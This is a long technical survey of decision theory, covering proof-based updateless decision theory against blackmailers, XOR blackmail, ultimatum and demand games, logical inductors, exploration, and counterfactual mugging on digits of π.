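Refusing everything can also be prudent. Suppose a bookmaker knows whether X is true and offers only the losing bet. PA proves that accepting whatever the bookmaker offers yields −1. Accepting only the first bet yields −1 if X is false and 0 if X is true, and accepting only the second yields the reverse. Refusing both yields 0 for certain, and no probability of X makes any other policy better. The worst-case rule and the expected-value rule agree here because the offer depends on X in a way that makes any accepted bet lose.

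Choosing whole policies corrects the worst-case rule only where PA proves a connection between the bets. Suppose there are n bets of this kind on different sentences, and PA proves that at least k of the sentences are true. Accepting every bet then guarantees 3k − (n − k) = 4k − n, which is positive if k is more than n/4. With a thousand undecidable sentences and no proved connection, the guarantee is −1,000, so the agent refuses every bet, although someone who gave each sentence a probability of ½ would expect to win 1,000 by accepting them all.

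A stronger theory removes some of these refusals. If X states that PA is consistent, an agent that searches for proofs in PA refuses the first bet, while an agent that searches for proofs in PA+1 accepts it with a guarantee of 3. But by Gödel's theorem, there is always another sentence on which the stronger agent refuses.

### A blackmailer who relies on a proof

In the third example, a blackmailer threatens the agent if PA+1 proves that the agent's policy is to pay. The agent gets 0 if there is no threat, −1 if it pays under threat, and −10 if it refuses under threat. A program that always refuses gets 0 if PA+1 is consistent. A program that always pays is threatened and gets −1.

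Modal UDT searches from the best outcome down, so the result may depend on which action it tests first for each outcome. Evaluation by rank settles the matter. Write P for "the agent's policy is to pay" and T for "the blackmailer makes the threat". Then

T ↔ □(¬□⊥ → P).

The formula ¬□⊥ is false only at rank 0, so T is true at rank n if P is true at every rank from 1 to n − 1. When n is 0 or 1, there are no such ranks, so T is true whatever the agent does.

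| Rank | PA, refusal first | PA, payment first | PA+2, refusal first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | refuse, threat | pay, threat | refuse, threat |
| 1 | pay, threat | refuse, threat | refuse, threat |
| 2 | pay, threat | pay, no threat | refuse, no threat |
| 3 | pay, threat | refuse, no threat | refuse, no threat |
| 4 and above | pay, threat | default, no threat | refuse, no threat |
| Actual utility | −1 | 0 | 0 |

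Suppose the agent uses PA and considers refusal first. At rank 0 everything is provable, so the agent proves that refusing yields 0, and it refuses. The blackmailer threatens it anyway, so the claim is false at rank 0 and can't be proved at rank 1. At rank 1 the agent instead proves that paying yields 0, which is true at rank 0 only because the agent doesn't pay there, and it pays. From rank 2 onward, the best outcome it can prove is −1, from paying, so it still pays. Because the agent pays at every rank from 1 up, PA+1 proves that it pays, and the blackmailer threatens it.

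**PA, payment first.** This agent refuses at rank 1, which is enough to stop PA+1 from proving that it pays. It escapes the threat but has no proof that any of its actions leads to 0. At high ranks it finds no proof and takes its default action. Even if that action is to pay, the blackmailer cannot prove it and leaves the agent alone.

**PA+2, refusal first.** This agent proves that refusing yields 0, refuses, and gets 0.

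PA+2 is the first theory in the sequence that can prove that refusing prevents the threat. If PA+1 were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that the agent pays. The proof must therefore rule out an inconsistency in PA+1, which PA+2 does by taking the consistency of PA+1 as an axiom. An agent that searches for proofs in PA+1 and tests refusal first ends up with a policy of paying, but PA+1 cannot prove this, so the agent never receives the threat and gets 0.

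The axiom of PA+2 is also the φ we would get by following the proof of the optimality theorem, where φ states what happens to a program that always takes a given action. PA already proves that a constant payer gets −1, and "a constant refuser gets 0" is equivalent to the consistency of PA+1. PA+2 also meets the condition of the comparison theorem from *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, with the constant refuser as the rival.

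Neither theorem applies, however, because the problem is not extensional. The constant payer and the PA+1 agent have the same policy, but the payer gets −1 and the PA+1 agent gets 0. For an agent that searches PA+2 and tests payment first, the proof fails at the step where the agent must prove that refusing would give it the same outcome as the constant refuser. The agent cannot prove this, so it falls back on its default action, though it still avoids the threat.

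The blackmailer can also switch to a stronger theory. Suppose it uses PA+k, and the agent tests refusal first and searches for proofs in PA+n. The agent is threatened and pays if n is less than k, but refuses and isn't threatened if n is greater than k. So a blackmailer who switches to PA+5 can extract payment from an agent that was safe with PA+2.

More power for the agent does not always help. In *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, an agent with an oracle for PA did badly against a predictor that used ZFC proofs of limited length. Give the blackmailer the predictor's method here:

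1. The blackmailer's search is finite, so PA can trace it and prove whether the threat comes.
2. If it does, the agent proves that paying yields −1 and refusing yields −10, so it pays.
3. If it does not, the agent proves that refusing yields 0. If it tests refusal first, it refuses.
4. The agent therefore pays exactly when the blackmailer finds a proof that it pays.

The sentence "the agent pays" is now equivalent to the statement that it is provable, like Henkin's sentence. If the length limit is large enough for a bounded version of Löb's theorem to apply, the blackmailer finds the proof, threatens the agent, and collects the payment. An agent that always refuses would get 0. This agent loses because it treats the threat as an established fact before it chooses.

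### XOR blackmail

In a better-known case, the letter-writer has no power over the disaster. *Termite dilemma* describes an honest and excellent predictor who writes to the owner of an apartment building that exactly one of two things is true: the owner will pay the predictor $1,000, or the building already has termites, which would cost $1 million to control. The problem is also called "XOR blackmail", where "XOR" means "exactly one of the two". In the entry, Yudkowsky objects to calling this blackmail because people don't normally use the word that way.

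An EDT agent pays because paying is evidence that there are no termites, while a CDT agent refuses because paying cannot remove termites. Updateless agents are therefore not the only ones that refuse this demand. In the earlier story of the researcher and his virus, however, a CDT agent pays once the virus is out.

Soares and Fallenstein give a version with a stock-trading program, which they call Evidential Blackmail. There is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost the program $150 million. A researcher who knows whether the scandal is coming asks for $100 million, and sends his message only if exactly one of "the program will pay" and "there is a scandal" is true. In millions of dollars, the two policies have these values:

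- pay on receiving the message: 0.996 × (−100) + 0.004 × (−150) = −100.2
- refuse on receiving the message: 0.996 × 0 + 0.004 × (−150) = −0.6

A program that would pay gets the message whenever there is no scandal and gains nothing by paying, while one that would refuse gets it only when there is a scandal. The scandal is equally likely under both policies, so it adds the same expected loss to each, and refusing is better whenever the probability of a scandal is below 1. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* gives the same argument for an agent that uses probabilities to choose its policy. It also makes explicit that the predictor has to simulate the agent's response to the message even when the predictor doesn't send it.

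For the proof-based agent, the argument depends on what goes into its theory. If the world program contains the 0.4% chance, PA proves both values and the agent refuses. But if the agent adds the content of the letter to PA as an axiom when it arrives, the new theory proves that paying means no scandal and a loss of 100, while refusing means a scandal and a loss of 150. The agent then pays, just as an EDT agent does. Both conditionals follow correctly from a true letter, but the agent makes the mistake of conditioning on the letter before comparing policies.

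Leaving the letter out is not enough if the scandal depends on an undecidable sentence instead of chance. Paying then yields −150 or −100, and refusing yields −150 or 0. Both policies guarantee only −150, so the lower-bound rule ranks them equally. Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm finds no exact outcome for either and outputs the first policy on its list. Refusing is at least as good however the sentence turns out, but comparing only the worst cases does not show this. The agent's resistance to XOR blackmail therefore depends on the probability in the world program as well as on choosing a policy.

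### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split $10 with a responder. If the responder accepts, both get their shares; if not, both get nothing. CDT and EDT responders both accept $1, since it is better than nothing. *Ultimatum Game* considers what happens when a CDT or EDT proposer can simulate an updateless responder's reply to every offer from $1 to $9.

The proposer will make the lowest offer that the responder accepts, so a policy earns the responder that amount. There are 2⁹ = 512 policies, and the best is to accept $9 and reject everything lower. A proof-based responder finds no policy that provably yields $10, then finds a proof that accepting only $9 yields $9. The proposer offers $9 and keeps $1.

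This result requires the responder to choose a whole policy at once. Suppose it instead decides on each offer separately and can prove nothing about its other replies. Accepting a given offer guarantees $1, because the lowest offer it accepts is then at least $1. Rejecting the offer guarantees nothing, because it might reject all the others too. The responder therefore accepts every offer, and the proposer gives it $1, which is $8 less than it would get by choosing a whole policy.

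The proposer must also learn the responder's policy before making an offer, and the responder's theory must prove that the proposer will act on that policy. If a proof-based proposer faces a CDT responder, the proposer has the advantage, because it can prove that the responder will accept $1, so it offers $1 and keeps $9.

If both sides are updateless, each wants the other to take its policy as given. *Ultimatum Game* compares this to a war of precommitments in which neither side has an obvious way to commit first. A proposer that gives $9 to any responder that insists on it encourages responders to insist. According to the article, nobody has derived a formal solution for two such agents in any plausible system.

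In experiments, people neither accept every offer nor insist on $9. In one set of results in the article, responders accepted $5 in 96% of cases, $4 in 79%, $3 in 45%, $2 in 27% and $1 in 20%. A proposer facing these responders would keep an average of $4.80 by offering $5, but only $1.80 by offering $1. People are also far more willing to accept $2 if they know that the experimenter does not allow the proposer to offer more. A policy of rejecting low offers is useful only if it can raise the offer, and the subjects seem to respond to this. This does not show that they reason like updateless agents, since a habit learned in repeated dealings could produce the same pattern.

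### The demand game

In Slepnev's game with the numbers from 0 to 10, the updateless agent does worse than the human. It can prove that the human writes 9, so it accepts $1.

Proof-based UDT doesn't take into account that the human would probably not risk writing 9 against an agent known to always write 5. Choosing policies was supposed to make this reasoning possible, but a policy in proof-based UDT is a response to observations, and the agent can calculate the human's 9 without observing it. PA proves "the human writes 9" without any assumption about the agent, so it also proves that if the agent writes 5, both get nothing. The human chose 9 because of a general belief about how UDT agents behave, but the agent's conditionals don't include this connection.

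If the human instead ran the agent's program and wrote whatever was left over, PA would prove that writing 10 yields $10, and the agent would claim everything. Under this rule, the agent claims as much as its opponent provably leaves it, however small that amount is. Its result in the demand game therefore depends on which player treats the other's number as fixed.

*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* reduces the game to a total of 3, where the interesting choices are to claim 1 or 2. If both players claim 2, both get nothing; otherwise each gets what it claimed. Readers pointed out that this resembles Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and the first to swerve loses face. The games differ slightly because a player who claims 1 gets 1 whatever the other does, while a driver who swerves would prefer the other to swerve too.

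In the smaller game, a player can also exploit an imperfect predictor. Suppose the other player correctly predicts a claim of 2 with probability p, and claims 1 when it does. Claiming 2 is worth 2p on average and claiming 1 is worth 1, so claiming 2 is better whenever p exceeds ½.

The readers disagreed about what gives the human the advantage. One suggested that stupidity can help, since a rock resting on the gas pedal beats any driver at Chicken. Others replied that a rock has no preferences and so cannot win anything, or that the advantage comes from commitment. A player who writes down a number, shows it to the other player, and leaves the room gets the same result without a perfect predictor. Commitment fits the proofs better as an explanation, because the agent gives way when it can prove what the human's number is, regardless of how the human chose it.

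### Opponents that do not respond

An agent that rejects all unfair splits avoids such exploitation, but it does badly against an equally inflexible opponent. If the proposer's program always offers $1, a responder that always rejects less than $5 gets nothing instead of $1. Two such agents can fail even if both want to be fair. *Ultimatum Game* notes that if one considers $5 fair and the other $4.99, rejecting anything below their own figures can leave both with nothing.

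Proof-based UDT refuses an unfair split or other bad bargain only when it can prove that refusing changes the offer. Against a program that always offers $1, PA proves that accepting yields $1 and rejecting yields $0, so the agent accepts. It would also pay a blackmailer who provably threatens everyone regardless of their policies.

If the agent is unsure which kind of proposer it faces, its best policy depends on the probabilities in the world program. Suppose that with probability q the proposer always offers $1, and otherwise it simulates the responder. Insisting on $9 has an expected value of 9(1 − q) dollars and accepting $1 has a value of $1, so the agent insists on $9 unless q exceeds 8/9. If the proposer turns out to be the kind that always offers $1, the agent gets nothing, though no policy could have gotten more than $1. An updateless agent accepts this loss for the same reason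 that it pays in counterfactual mugging.

The article reports a compromise that Yudkowsky proposed in private discussion. The responder accepts any offer it considers fair and rejects lower offers with a probability just high enough that the proposer gains nothing by making them. If $5 is fair, it might accept $4 with probability 83%. The proposer then expects 0.83 × $6 = $4.98, slightly less than the $5 it would keep by offering an even split, and the responder expects $3.32. Players with slightly different ideas of fairness still usually reach a deal, but they sometimes reject a split that would have benefited both. Stuart Armstrong had earlier proved that a bargaining method can't avoid all such losses if it gives nobody a reason to misrepresent their preferences.

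The same idea protects a proposer. If a responder accepts only $9, the proposer can offer $9 half the time and $1 otherwise. The responder then gets $4.50 on average, less than if it had accepted $5. But proof-based UDT does not produce this behavior by itself. Even if it could choose graded policies, a UDT responder whose proposer simulates it would still insist on $9, because that provably yields more than an even split. The idea of a fair share has to come from outside the rule, and according to the article, nobody has derived it from a basic principle of decision-making.

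The article also distinguishes between a fixed opponent that someone designed and one that is part of the environment. Refusing a field's harvest because the yield is "unfair" would be foolish. But if a robot demands $9 because its designer expected others to give in, giving in rewards the designer. A proof-based agent can make this distinction only if the world program includes the designer's decision and its dependence on the agent's policy. If the world program begins after the robot has been built, the agent's proofs in PA treat the robot and the field alike, and the agent accepts what either one leaves it.

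## Replacing proofs by the probabilities of a logical inductor

Proof-based UDT ignores how likely a sentence is to be true if its theory can neither prove nor disprove it. A real program can check only short proofs, so it would also have to ignore this likelihood for sentences that are decidable but hard. The obvious remedy is to assign probabilities to mathematical sentences and choose actions by expected utility.

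*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains why standard probability theory does not supply such probabilities. Let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". If φ is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 logically implies it, and a sentence must be at least as probable as anything that implies it. A perfect probabilistic reasoner would therefore be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without time to compute the digit. A logical inductor is an algorithm that falls short of this ideal at any finite time but approaches it in the limit.

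### Sentences as assets

Garrabrant and colleagues treat each sentence as an asset. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The price of the share on day n, written Pₙ(φ), is the probability the inductor assigns to φ on that day. A slow process publishes theorems over time. On day n, for example, it might publish every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

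A trader is a program that issues an order to buy and sell shares each day. It is efficient if it computes its order for day n in time polynomial in n. Because some sentences' truth values are not yet known, we value the trader's shares under every assignment of truth values that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes all the theorems published so far true. The trader exploits the market if its net worth, over all days and all these assignments, has a lower bound but no upper bound.

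**A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.**

Suppose a market prices 1 + 1 = 2 at 50 cents forever. A trader that buys one share a day gains 50 cents a day once the theorem appears, so this market is not a logical inductor. A trader can also profit from undecidable sentences. Let φ and ψ be undecidable sentences such that PA proves "φ or ψ". Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 in total, and once the theorem "φ or ψ" appears, they are worth at least $10 under every remaining assignment. If the prices stay there, the trader can repeat the purchase without end. A logical inductor must therefore respect connections between undecidable sentences, like the one that made it profitable to take both bets on X and its negation.

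### How the algorithm sets its prices

The prices must allow for traders' orders, which themselves depend on the prices. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any price from 50 cents up would then profit whatever the price. To prevent this, Garrabrant and colleagues require a trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between.

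The algorithm has three parts:

1. **The market maker** takes a single trader and finds prices at which its order on day n gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences are true. Imagine a rule that raises the price of whatever the trader buys and lowers the price of whatever it sells, within the limits of $0 and $1. Because the rule is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives prices that it leaves unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot profit. The market maker searches for fractions close enough to these prices. Over all days, the trader gains less than $1.
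2. **The budgeter** modifies a trader so that it can never lose more than a set amount. It leaves the trader alone if the trader would have stayed within that amount anyway.
3. **The trading firm** combines more and more of these budgeted traders into one large trader, which exploits the market if any efficient trader does.

The market maker sets prices so that the trading firm cannot exploit the market, which means no efficient trader can either. The procedure is computable, but Garrabrant and colleagues call it impractical because it uses resources inefficiently and its good properties may take a very long time to appear.

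### What the prices are worth

A logical inductor assigns high probability to theorems that follow a pattern long before their proofs are found. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but PA cannot prove this for all inputs at once. PA can prove it for each n by running the program on n, which may take far longer than n days. The price on day n of "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" still approaches $1 as n grows. If it fell below 1 − ε infinitely often, a trader could buy a share each time, wait for the proof, and make a profit of at least ε. The same holds for any sequence of theorems that an efficient program can write down, however long their proofs are.

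The prices are also calibrated in a limited sense. If, among the sentences in a decidable sequence priced near 80% on their day, the proportion that are true converges, it converges to about 80%. Similarly, if no efficient method predicts very late digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10%. The condition that the proportion converges is necessary. Garrabrant and colleagues describe blocks of 1, 10, 100 and more sentences, where the sentences in each block are all true or all false, depending on one unpredictable digit. A price of 50% is reasonable for each sentence, but after a block of a billion true ones, far more than 50% of the sentences so far are true.

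The price of an undecidable sentence converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the price of an undecidable X went to 0. A trader with $1 could spend 50 cents on one share when the price fell below ½, 25 cents on another when it fell below ¼, and so on. Nothing ever refutes X, so under some assignment every share is worth $1. The trader would therefore risk only $1 while its possible worth grew without limit.

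This result concerns the limit, not any particular day. If we set every price on day 23 to 0, the market is still a logical inductor, because no trader can make unlimited profits from finitely many mistakes.

An agent using these prices accepts the earlier bet on X, which proof-based UDT refuses, whenever the price of X is above ¼. The limiting prices of an inductor over PA form a probability distribution over the consistent completions of PA, so they give an expected utility averaged over those completions, while the provable guarantee is the minimum over them. But if PA is sound, the guarantee holds for the decision the agent is making, whereas the price on a given day may be wrong.

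### The value of an action the agent never takes

The simplest agent built on these prices takes the action with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it. Scott Garrabrant shows how it can fail in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017). On each day n, the agent Aₙ outputs 5 or 10, and its utility is Uₙ = Aₙ/10. Writing Eₙ for expected values by the prices of day n, the agent is:

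```
A_n:
    if E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) > E_n(U_n | A_n = 10), return 5
    otherwise return 10
```

One would like the agent to end up taking 10. Garrabrant describes a logical inductor with which it takes 5 forever.

The example depends on conditional contracts, which a trader can make from ordinary shares. To bet on φ given ψ at a price of c, it buys one share of "φ and ψ" and sells c shares of ψ. If ψ turns out false, all these shares are worthless and the contract is void. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market and uses conditional contracts to hold the expected utility of taking 5 at 0.5 and that of taking 10 near 0. The agent takes 5. The trader's contracts about 5 were accurate and those about 10 are void, so it loses nothing and does the same the next day. Other traders can bet that 10 is worth more, but their contracts are void too, so they never earn enough to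 move the price.

This can happen although "if Aₙ = 10, then Uₙ = 1" has a very short proof for every n. The inductor learns to price this implication near $1, but a conditional probability is a ratio of two prices. Suppose "Aₙ = 10" has a price of 0.001 and "Aₙ = 10 and Uₙ = 0" has a price of 0.0009. The implication is then priced at about 0.9991, yet the expected utility given Aₙ = 10 is only 0.1. Both prices can shrink toward 0 while their ratio stays at 0.9.

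A price of exactly 0 would protect the agent in a way that a price slightly above 0 does not. When a sentence has price 0, Garrabrant and colleagues set every probability conditional on it to 1, since anything follows from a contradiction. The agent would therefore expect the best outcome from an action the inductor had completely ruled out, and would take it, as under the chicken rule.

One reader of Garrabrant's post asked whether the problem required such a rich trader. The reply was that the behavior of inductors is too hard to analyze precisely, so the example is a kind of worst case. The same reader proposed giving money to traders who would keep the price of every action above some minimum. This would not help, because the bad trader loses money only if the agent actually takes 10.

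Another commenter pointed out that an agent with a halting oracle solves the five-and-ten problem even without a chicken rule, so the fault may lie in the approximation rather than the decision rule. An inductor that obeys propositional logic exactly and gives every proved sentence probability 1 would also solve this instance, because it would give "Aₙ = 10 and Uₙ = 0" a price of 0. But the reason for using an inductor was to handle decisions where the agent lacks the computing power to prove what its actions lead to, and this repair depends on such proofs.

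Two other proposals keep separate beliefs about each possible action. Benson-Tilsen describes training a separate set of prices for each action. The prices for the actions the agent really takes form a good inductor, but he expects the others to suffer from spurious counterfactuals. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* considers adding new sentences to the inductor's language, of the form "if the agent took action B, A would happen". The only firm requirement is that when the agent does take B, such a sentence is true only if A happens. Proofs about what the agent will do then no longer determine what would follow from its other actions, but the agent may believe almost anything about an action it never takes. The post argues that one can exploit an agent unless these beliefs agree with its conditional expectations. It looks for extra axioms that would make the two converge, but does not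 yet construct a theory with such axioms.

### Exploring on unpredictable rounds

A more direct remedy is to make the agent try every action now and then. Garrabrant adds two lines, with a small number ε:

```
A_n:
    if P_n(A_n = 5) < ε, return 5
    if P_n(A_n = 10) < ε, return 10
    if E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) > E_n(U_n | A_n = 10), return 5
    otherwise return 10
```

The new lines are a chicken rule for probabilities, which makes the agent take any action it considers sufficiently unlikely. Suppose it would otherwise always take 5. Then "Aₙ = 10" is true exactly when its price is below ε. Traders would buy if they could predict that the price would be below ε, and sell if they could predict that it would be above. The price therefore settles so close to ε that no efficient trader can tell which side it is on. The agent takes 10 in about a fraction ε of the rounds, and these rounds look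 random to the traders.

In those rounds, the contracts about taking 10 are no longer void. The rich trader loses its money, the inductor learns that taking 10 yields a utility of 1, and the agent eventually takes 10 in all but about a fraction ε of the rounds.

An agent that explores also tries its worst actions. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* gives the example of a button that destroys the world, which an exploring agent eventually presses. The post favors an agent that experiments only when it expects the information to be worth the risk. Proving that such an agent learns enough probably requires assuming that the world contains no traps and that the agent is nearly sure of this. An environment that can detect exploration may also punish it, and then an agent that expects an action to go badly never learns that taking it regularly would be fine.

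Garrabrant's deeper objection is that the agent can now take an action either because it looks best or because the agent is exploring. The two cases may have different consequences, in particular because another player may be able to predict the action in one case but not the other. Suppose the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an equally powerful program that tries to imitate it, and both start by cooperating. When the agent explores by defecting, the other program does not predict this and cooperates, so the agent gains by defecting and learns to defect. The other program learns to expect this and defects too, but the agent never learns that its own change led to its opponent's.

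He makes this exact with a new utility function, in which the inductor's own price serves as the prediction. Multiplied by 1,000, the utility is

Aₙ + 100 · Pₙ(Aₙ = 5).

The agent gets what it takes, plus up to 100 for having been expected to take 5. With ε at 1%, the rewards are:

| The agent usually takes | Reward in a round where it takes 5 | Reward in a round where it takes 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
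| 5 | 104 | 109 | about 104 |
| 10 | 6 | 11 | about 11 |

A policy of taking 5 earns far more than a policy of taking 10, but in both rows the agent gets 5 more in the rounds where it takes 10. The price doesn't move when the agent explores, because the inductor does not predict the exploration. The agent therefore learns to take 10 and ends up with about 11. Its estimates accurately measure the gain from a rare departure while the prediction stays fixed, but not the value of a different policy.

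Bell, Linsefors and colleagues prove a related result for reinforcement learners that estimate the values of their actions. In problems like Newcomb's, such a learner can converge to a policy only if every action it chooses is optimal given that policy. In Garrabrant's game, "always take 10" passes this test, but "always take 5" fails because 10 is worth more to an agent that everyone expects to take 5. Their theorem doesn't cover logical inductors, but it suggests that the problem comes from learning by deviation rather than from something specific to prices on sentences.

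If a better predictor correctly predicted each explored round, taking 5 would yield 105 and taking 10 would yield 10, so the agent would learn to take 5 instead. Garrabrant uses such a predictor in his second example to avoid this difficulty.

### A fact the agent cannot set aside

The second obstacle is a version of counterfactual mugging. Each round has a bit bₙ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and PA does not settle which. The agent's inductor learns bₙ before the agent chooses. The predictor has its own inductor, Q, which is much more powerful but learns the bits only long afterward. It therefore gives bₙ = 0 a probability of ½. It also knows exactly what the agent would do if someone fed it a false value of the bit. The utility, again multiplied by 1,000, is

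Aₙ + bₙ · 100 · Qₙ(Aₙ = 5 | bₙ = 0).

When the bit is 1, the agent receives up to 100 extra if the predictor expects that it would have taken 5 had the bit been 0. Ignoring exploration, the four policies have these values:

| If the bit is 0 | If the bit is 1 | Utility when 0 | Utility when 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| take 5 | take 10 | 5 | 110 | 57.5 |
| take 5 | take 5 | 5 | 105 | 55 |
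| take 10 | take 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| take 10 | take 5 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |

The agent learns the third policy. When the bit is 0, it gains nothing from the prediction, so it takes 10. When the bit is 1, the agent can no longer affect what it would have done had the bit been 0, so it takes 10 again. Exploration only confirms that taking 10 yields 5 more than taking 5 in either case. If the agent did not know the bit, it would have to treat both cases alike, and it would learn that taking 5 yields 55 on average and taking 10 yields only 10, so knowing the bit lowers its average utility by 45.

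Garrabrant argues that this situation is common. Someone with no secret may still refuse to answer certain questions, even though refusing does them some social harm, so that a refusal would reveal nothing if they did have a secret. Much of poker strategy consists of making the same bet with different hands for this reason.

An agent with an ordinary prior can solve the problem by choosing a policy before it updates on the bit. A logical inductor has no such prior to go back to. Its later prices come from trading, which reflects published theorems and the traders' own computations together, rather than from conditioning its first prices on what it has observed. Its early prices also may not make sense as probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which, on day 17, "φ and ψ" has a price of 0.12 and ψ alone a price of 0.01. Without a cap, dividing the first price by the second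 would give a probability of 1,200% for φ given ψ.

In the example, one could hide the bit from a second inductor and use that inductor to choose the policy. This works because the bit comes from outside. If the agent could compute the bit itself, the traders in any comparably powerful inductor could compute it too, even if it were hidden from them.

*A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* runs into this difference. It describes an agent with one part that produces logical facts and another that chooses a policy. It acknowledges that this design mistakes uncertainty about which logical theory is true for uncertainty about computations. A prior over theories can express uncertainty about whether an undecidable axiom holds, but not about what a halting program outputs, because any theory that includes basic arithmetic proves the output and so all the candidate theories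 agree on it. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* likewise says that none of the proposals it considers can deal with counterfactual mugging.

### Hypotheses that must keep their promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) takes a different approach to the first obstacle. The agent faces a sequence of decision problems, each a finite list of options. In round t it picks one option and receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The theory assigns no reward to the options the agent didn't pick, and the agent never considers what they would have brought.

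A hypothesis is an efficient program that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward for taking it. The agent also states an estimate of the reward it will get. It must meet two requirements:

1. **No overestimation.** In the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
2. **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must test it by taking the options it recommends. The sum of (reward − promise) over these tests must fall without limit as the agent goes on rejecting it.

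Neither requirement is enough alone. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, whatever it chooses, and one that always estimates 1 has no hypotheses to test, because none can predict a value above 1.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by having hypotheses compete in an auction each round. Each hypothesis has an account and receives a small allowance. It bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is less. The highest bid becomes the agent's estimate, and the agent takes the option that the winner recommends. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. The agent must use more computing time than the hypotheses, but only slightly more.

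In the five-and-ten problem with rewards of 0.5 and 1, suppose "take 5, promise 0.5" wins at first. The hypothesis "take 10, promise 1" saves its allowance until it can bid a little more than 0.5. It then wins a round, pays its balance and receives 1, so from then on it can bid 1 every time. The rich trader's trick doesn't work here because a hypothesis that predicts a low reward for taking 10 cannot bet against that action, and can only recommend another action and be outbid.

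Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money. In one of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, the first hypothesis receives an allowance of 1/n in round n, which adds up to about 14 over a million rounds. If it promises 1 for a worthless option and its rivals bid 0.5, it can pay for fewer than 30 tests in that time. Tests are therefore much rarer than they would be with a fixed exploration rate, but they never stop, so an option that could cause an irreversible catastrophe is still dangerous.

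The main guarantee is as follows:

**Suppose an efficient method picks out one option in each round, together with a number Lₜ, and the agent gets at least Lₜ whenever it takes that option. Then in the long run, the agent's average reward is at least the average of Lₜ.**

This holds because of the hypothesis that recommends this option and promises Lₜ. It never breaks its promise, so no series of tests can discredit it, and the agent can reject it only finitely often. After the last rejection, the agent's estimates are at least Lₜ. Since the agent does not overestimate, its average reward is at least the average of Lₜ.

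The result resembles the basic fact about proof-based UDT, that a sound agent gets at least its best provable guarantee. Here the option only has to yield Lₜ, and nobody has to prove that it does. However, the result applies to averages over an infinite sequence of decisions and does not guarantee anything about any single decision.

The agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem when the predictor is reliable, because that option always pays the million. A similar theorem covers payoffs that are random, or that look random to an agent with limited computing power. If one option pays the value of a remote binary digit of π and another pays a known amount x, the agent learns to take the digit when x is below ½ and the known amount when x is above ½.

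In most learning theory, the goal is instead to minimize regret, the difference between the reward of the best alternative and the reward the agent got. Oesterheld and colleagues object that this can require an agent to do badly. In their version of Newcomb's problem, let p be the probability that the agent takes option 1. Option 1 gives a reward of ¼ + p/2, and option 2 gives p/4 more. An agent that always takes option 1 gets 0.75 but has a regret of 0.25, while one that always takes option 2 gets 0.25 and has no regret. They also object that regret minimization and the exploring inductor both require agents to randomize, because they think a theory of choice should not depend on having a source of randomness. However, they conjecture that one could build their kind of agent from logical inductors that explore.

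Two such agents can cooperate when they play each other, but they don't have to. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a pair of their agents can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself with a fixed move, whatever the other player does. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each player can guarantee itself 1, so some pairs end up cooperating in nearly every round. Other pairs that satisfy the same requirements end up defecting in nearly every round.

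The guarantee does not help in Garrabrant's first prediction game if the agent can read the price p of "the agent takes 5" before it chooses. With rewards multiplied by 1,000, the hypothesis "take 10, promise 10 + 100p" always promises exactly the reward that taking 10 gives. The agent must therefore take 10 in almost every round, and if the predictor learns this, the agent's reward falls to about 10, whereas a program that always took 5 would get 105.

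In the game with the hidden bit, the two requirements rule out the best policy. Suppose an agent that sees the bit takes 5 when it is 0 and 10 when it is 1, and the predictor knows this. The agent's average reward is 57.5. A hypothesis that always recommends 10 can promise 10 when the bit is 0 and 110 when it is 1. Both promises are accurate, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often, and its estimates must average at least 60, which overestimates what it earns. An agent that meets the requirements cannot keep to this policy, because it judges every round by the best reward available once it has seen the bit. The theory is explicitly about maximizing the reward of the current decision.

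The same agent would learn the best policy if it had to choose among the four policies in each round before seeing the bit. Each policy would then be a lottery, and by the theorem for random payoffs the agent would eventually earn at least 57.5 on average. But this requires whoever sets up the rounds to decide which facts the agent learns only after choosing. When the agent works out a fact for itself, no outside event marks when it should have chosen.

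## Choosing a policy before the mathematics is known

Omega can also run counterfactual mugging with a distant digit D of π in place of the coin. If D is even, Omega asks the agent for $100. If D is odd, Omega pays the agent $10,000, provided it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 had D been even. Before computing D, an agent that thinks both cases equally likely values the policy of paying at $4,950 and the policy of refusing at $0, as with an ordinary coin. But by the time Omega asks for the money, the agent has computed D and knows that it is even.

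A proof-based agent refuses to pay. PA can compute D, so if D is even, PA proves that paying yields −100 and refusing yields 0. With the ordinary coin, the world program computed the payoffs for both outcomes and returned their average. Here it computes only the payoff for the actual parity of D. Limiting proof length doesn't help. If the agent finds no proof about D, paying guarantees only −100, the lower of its two possible payoffs (−100 and 10,000), while refusing still guarantees 0. To pay, the agent would have to assign weights to the odd and even cases, which its decision rule doesn't do.

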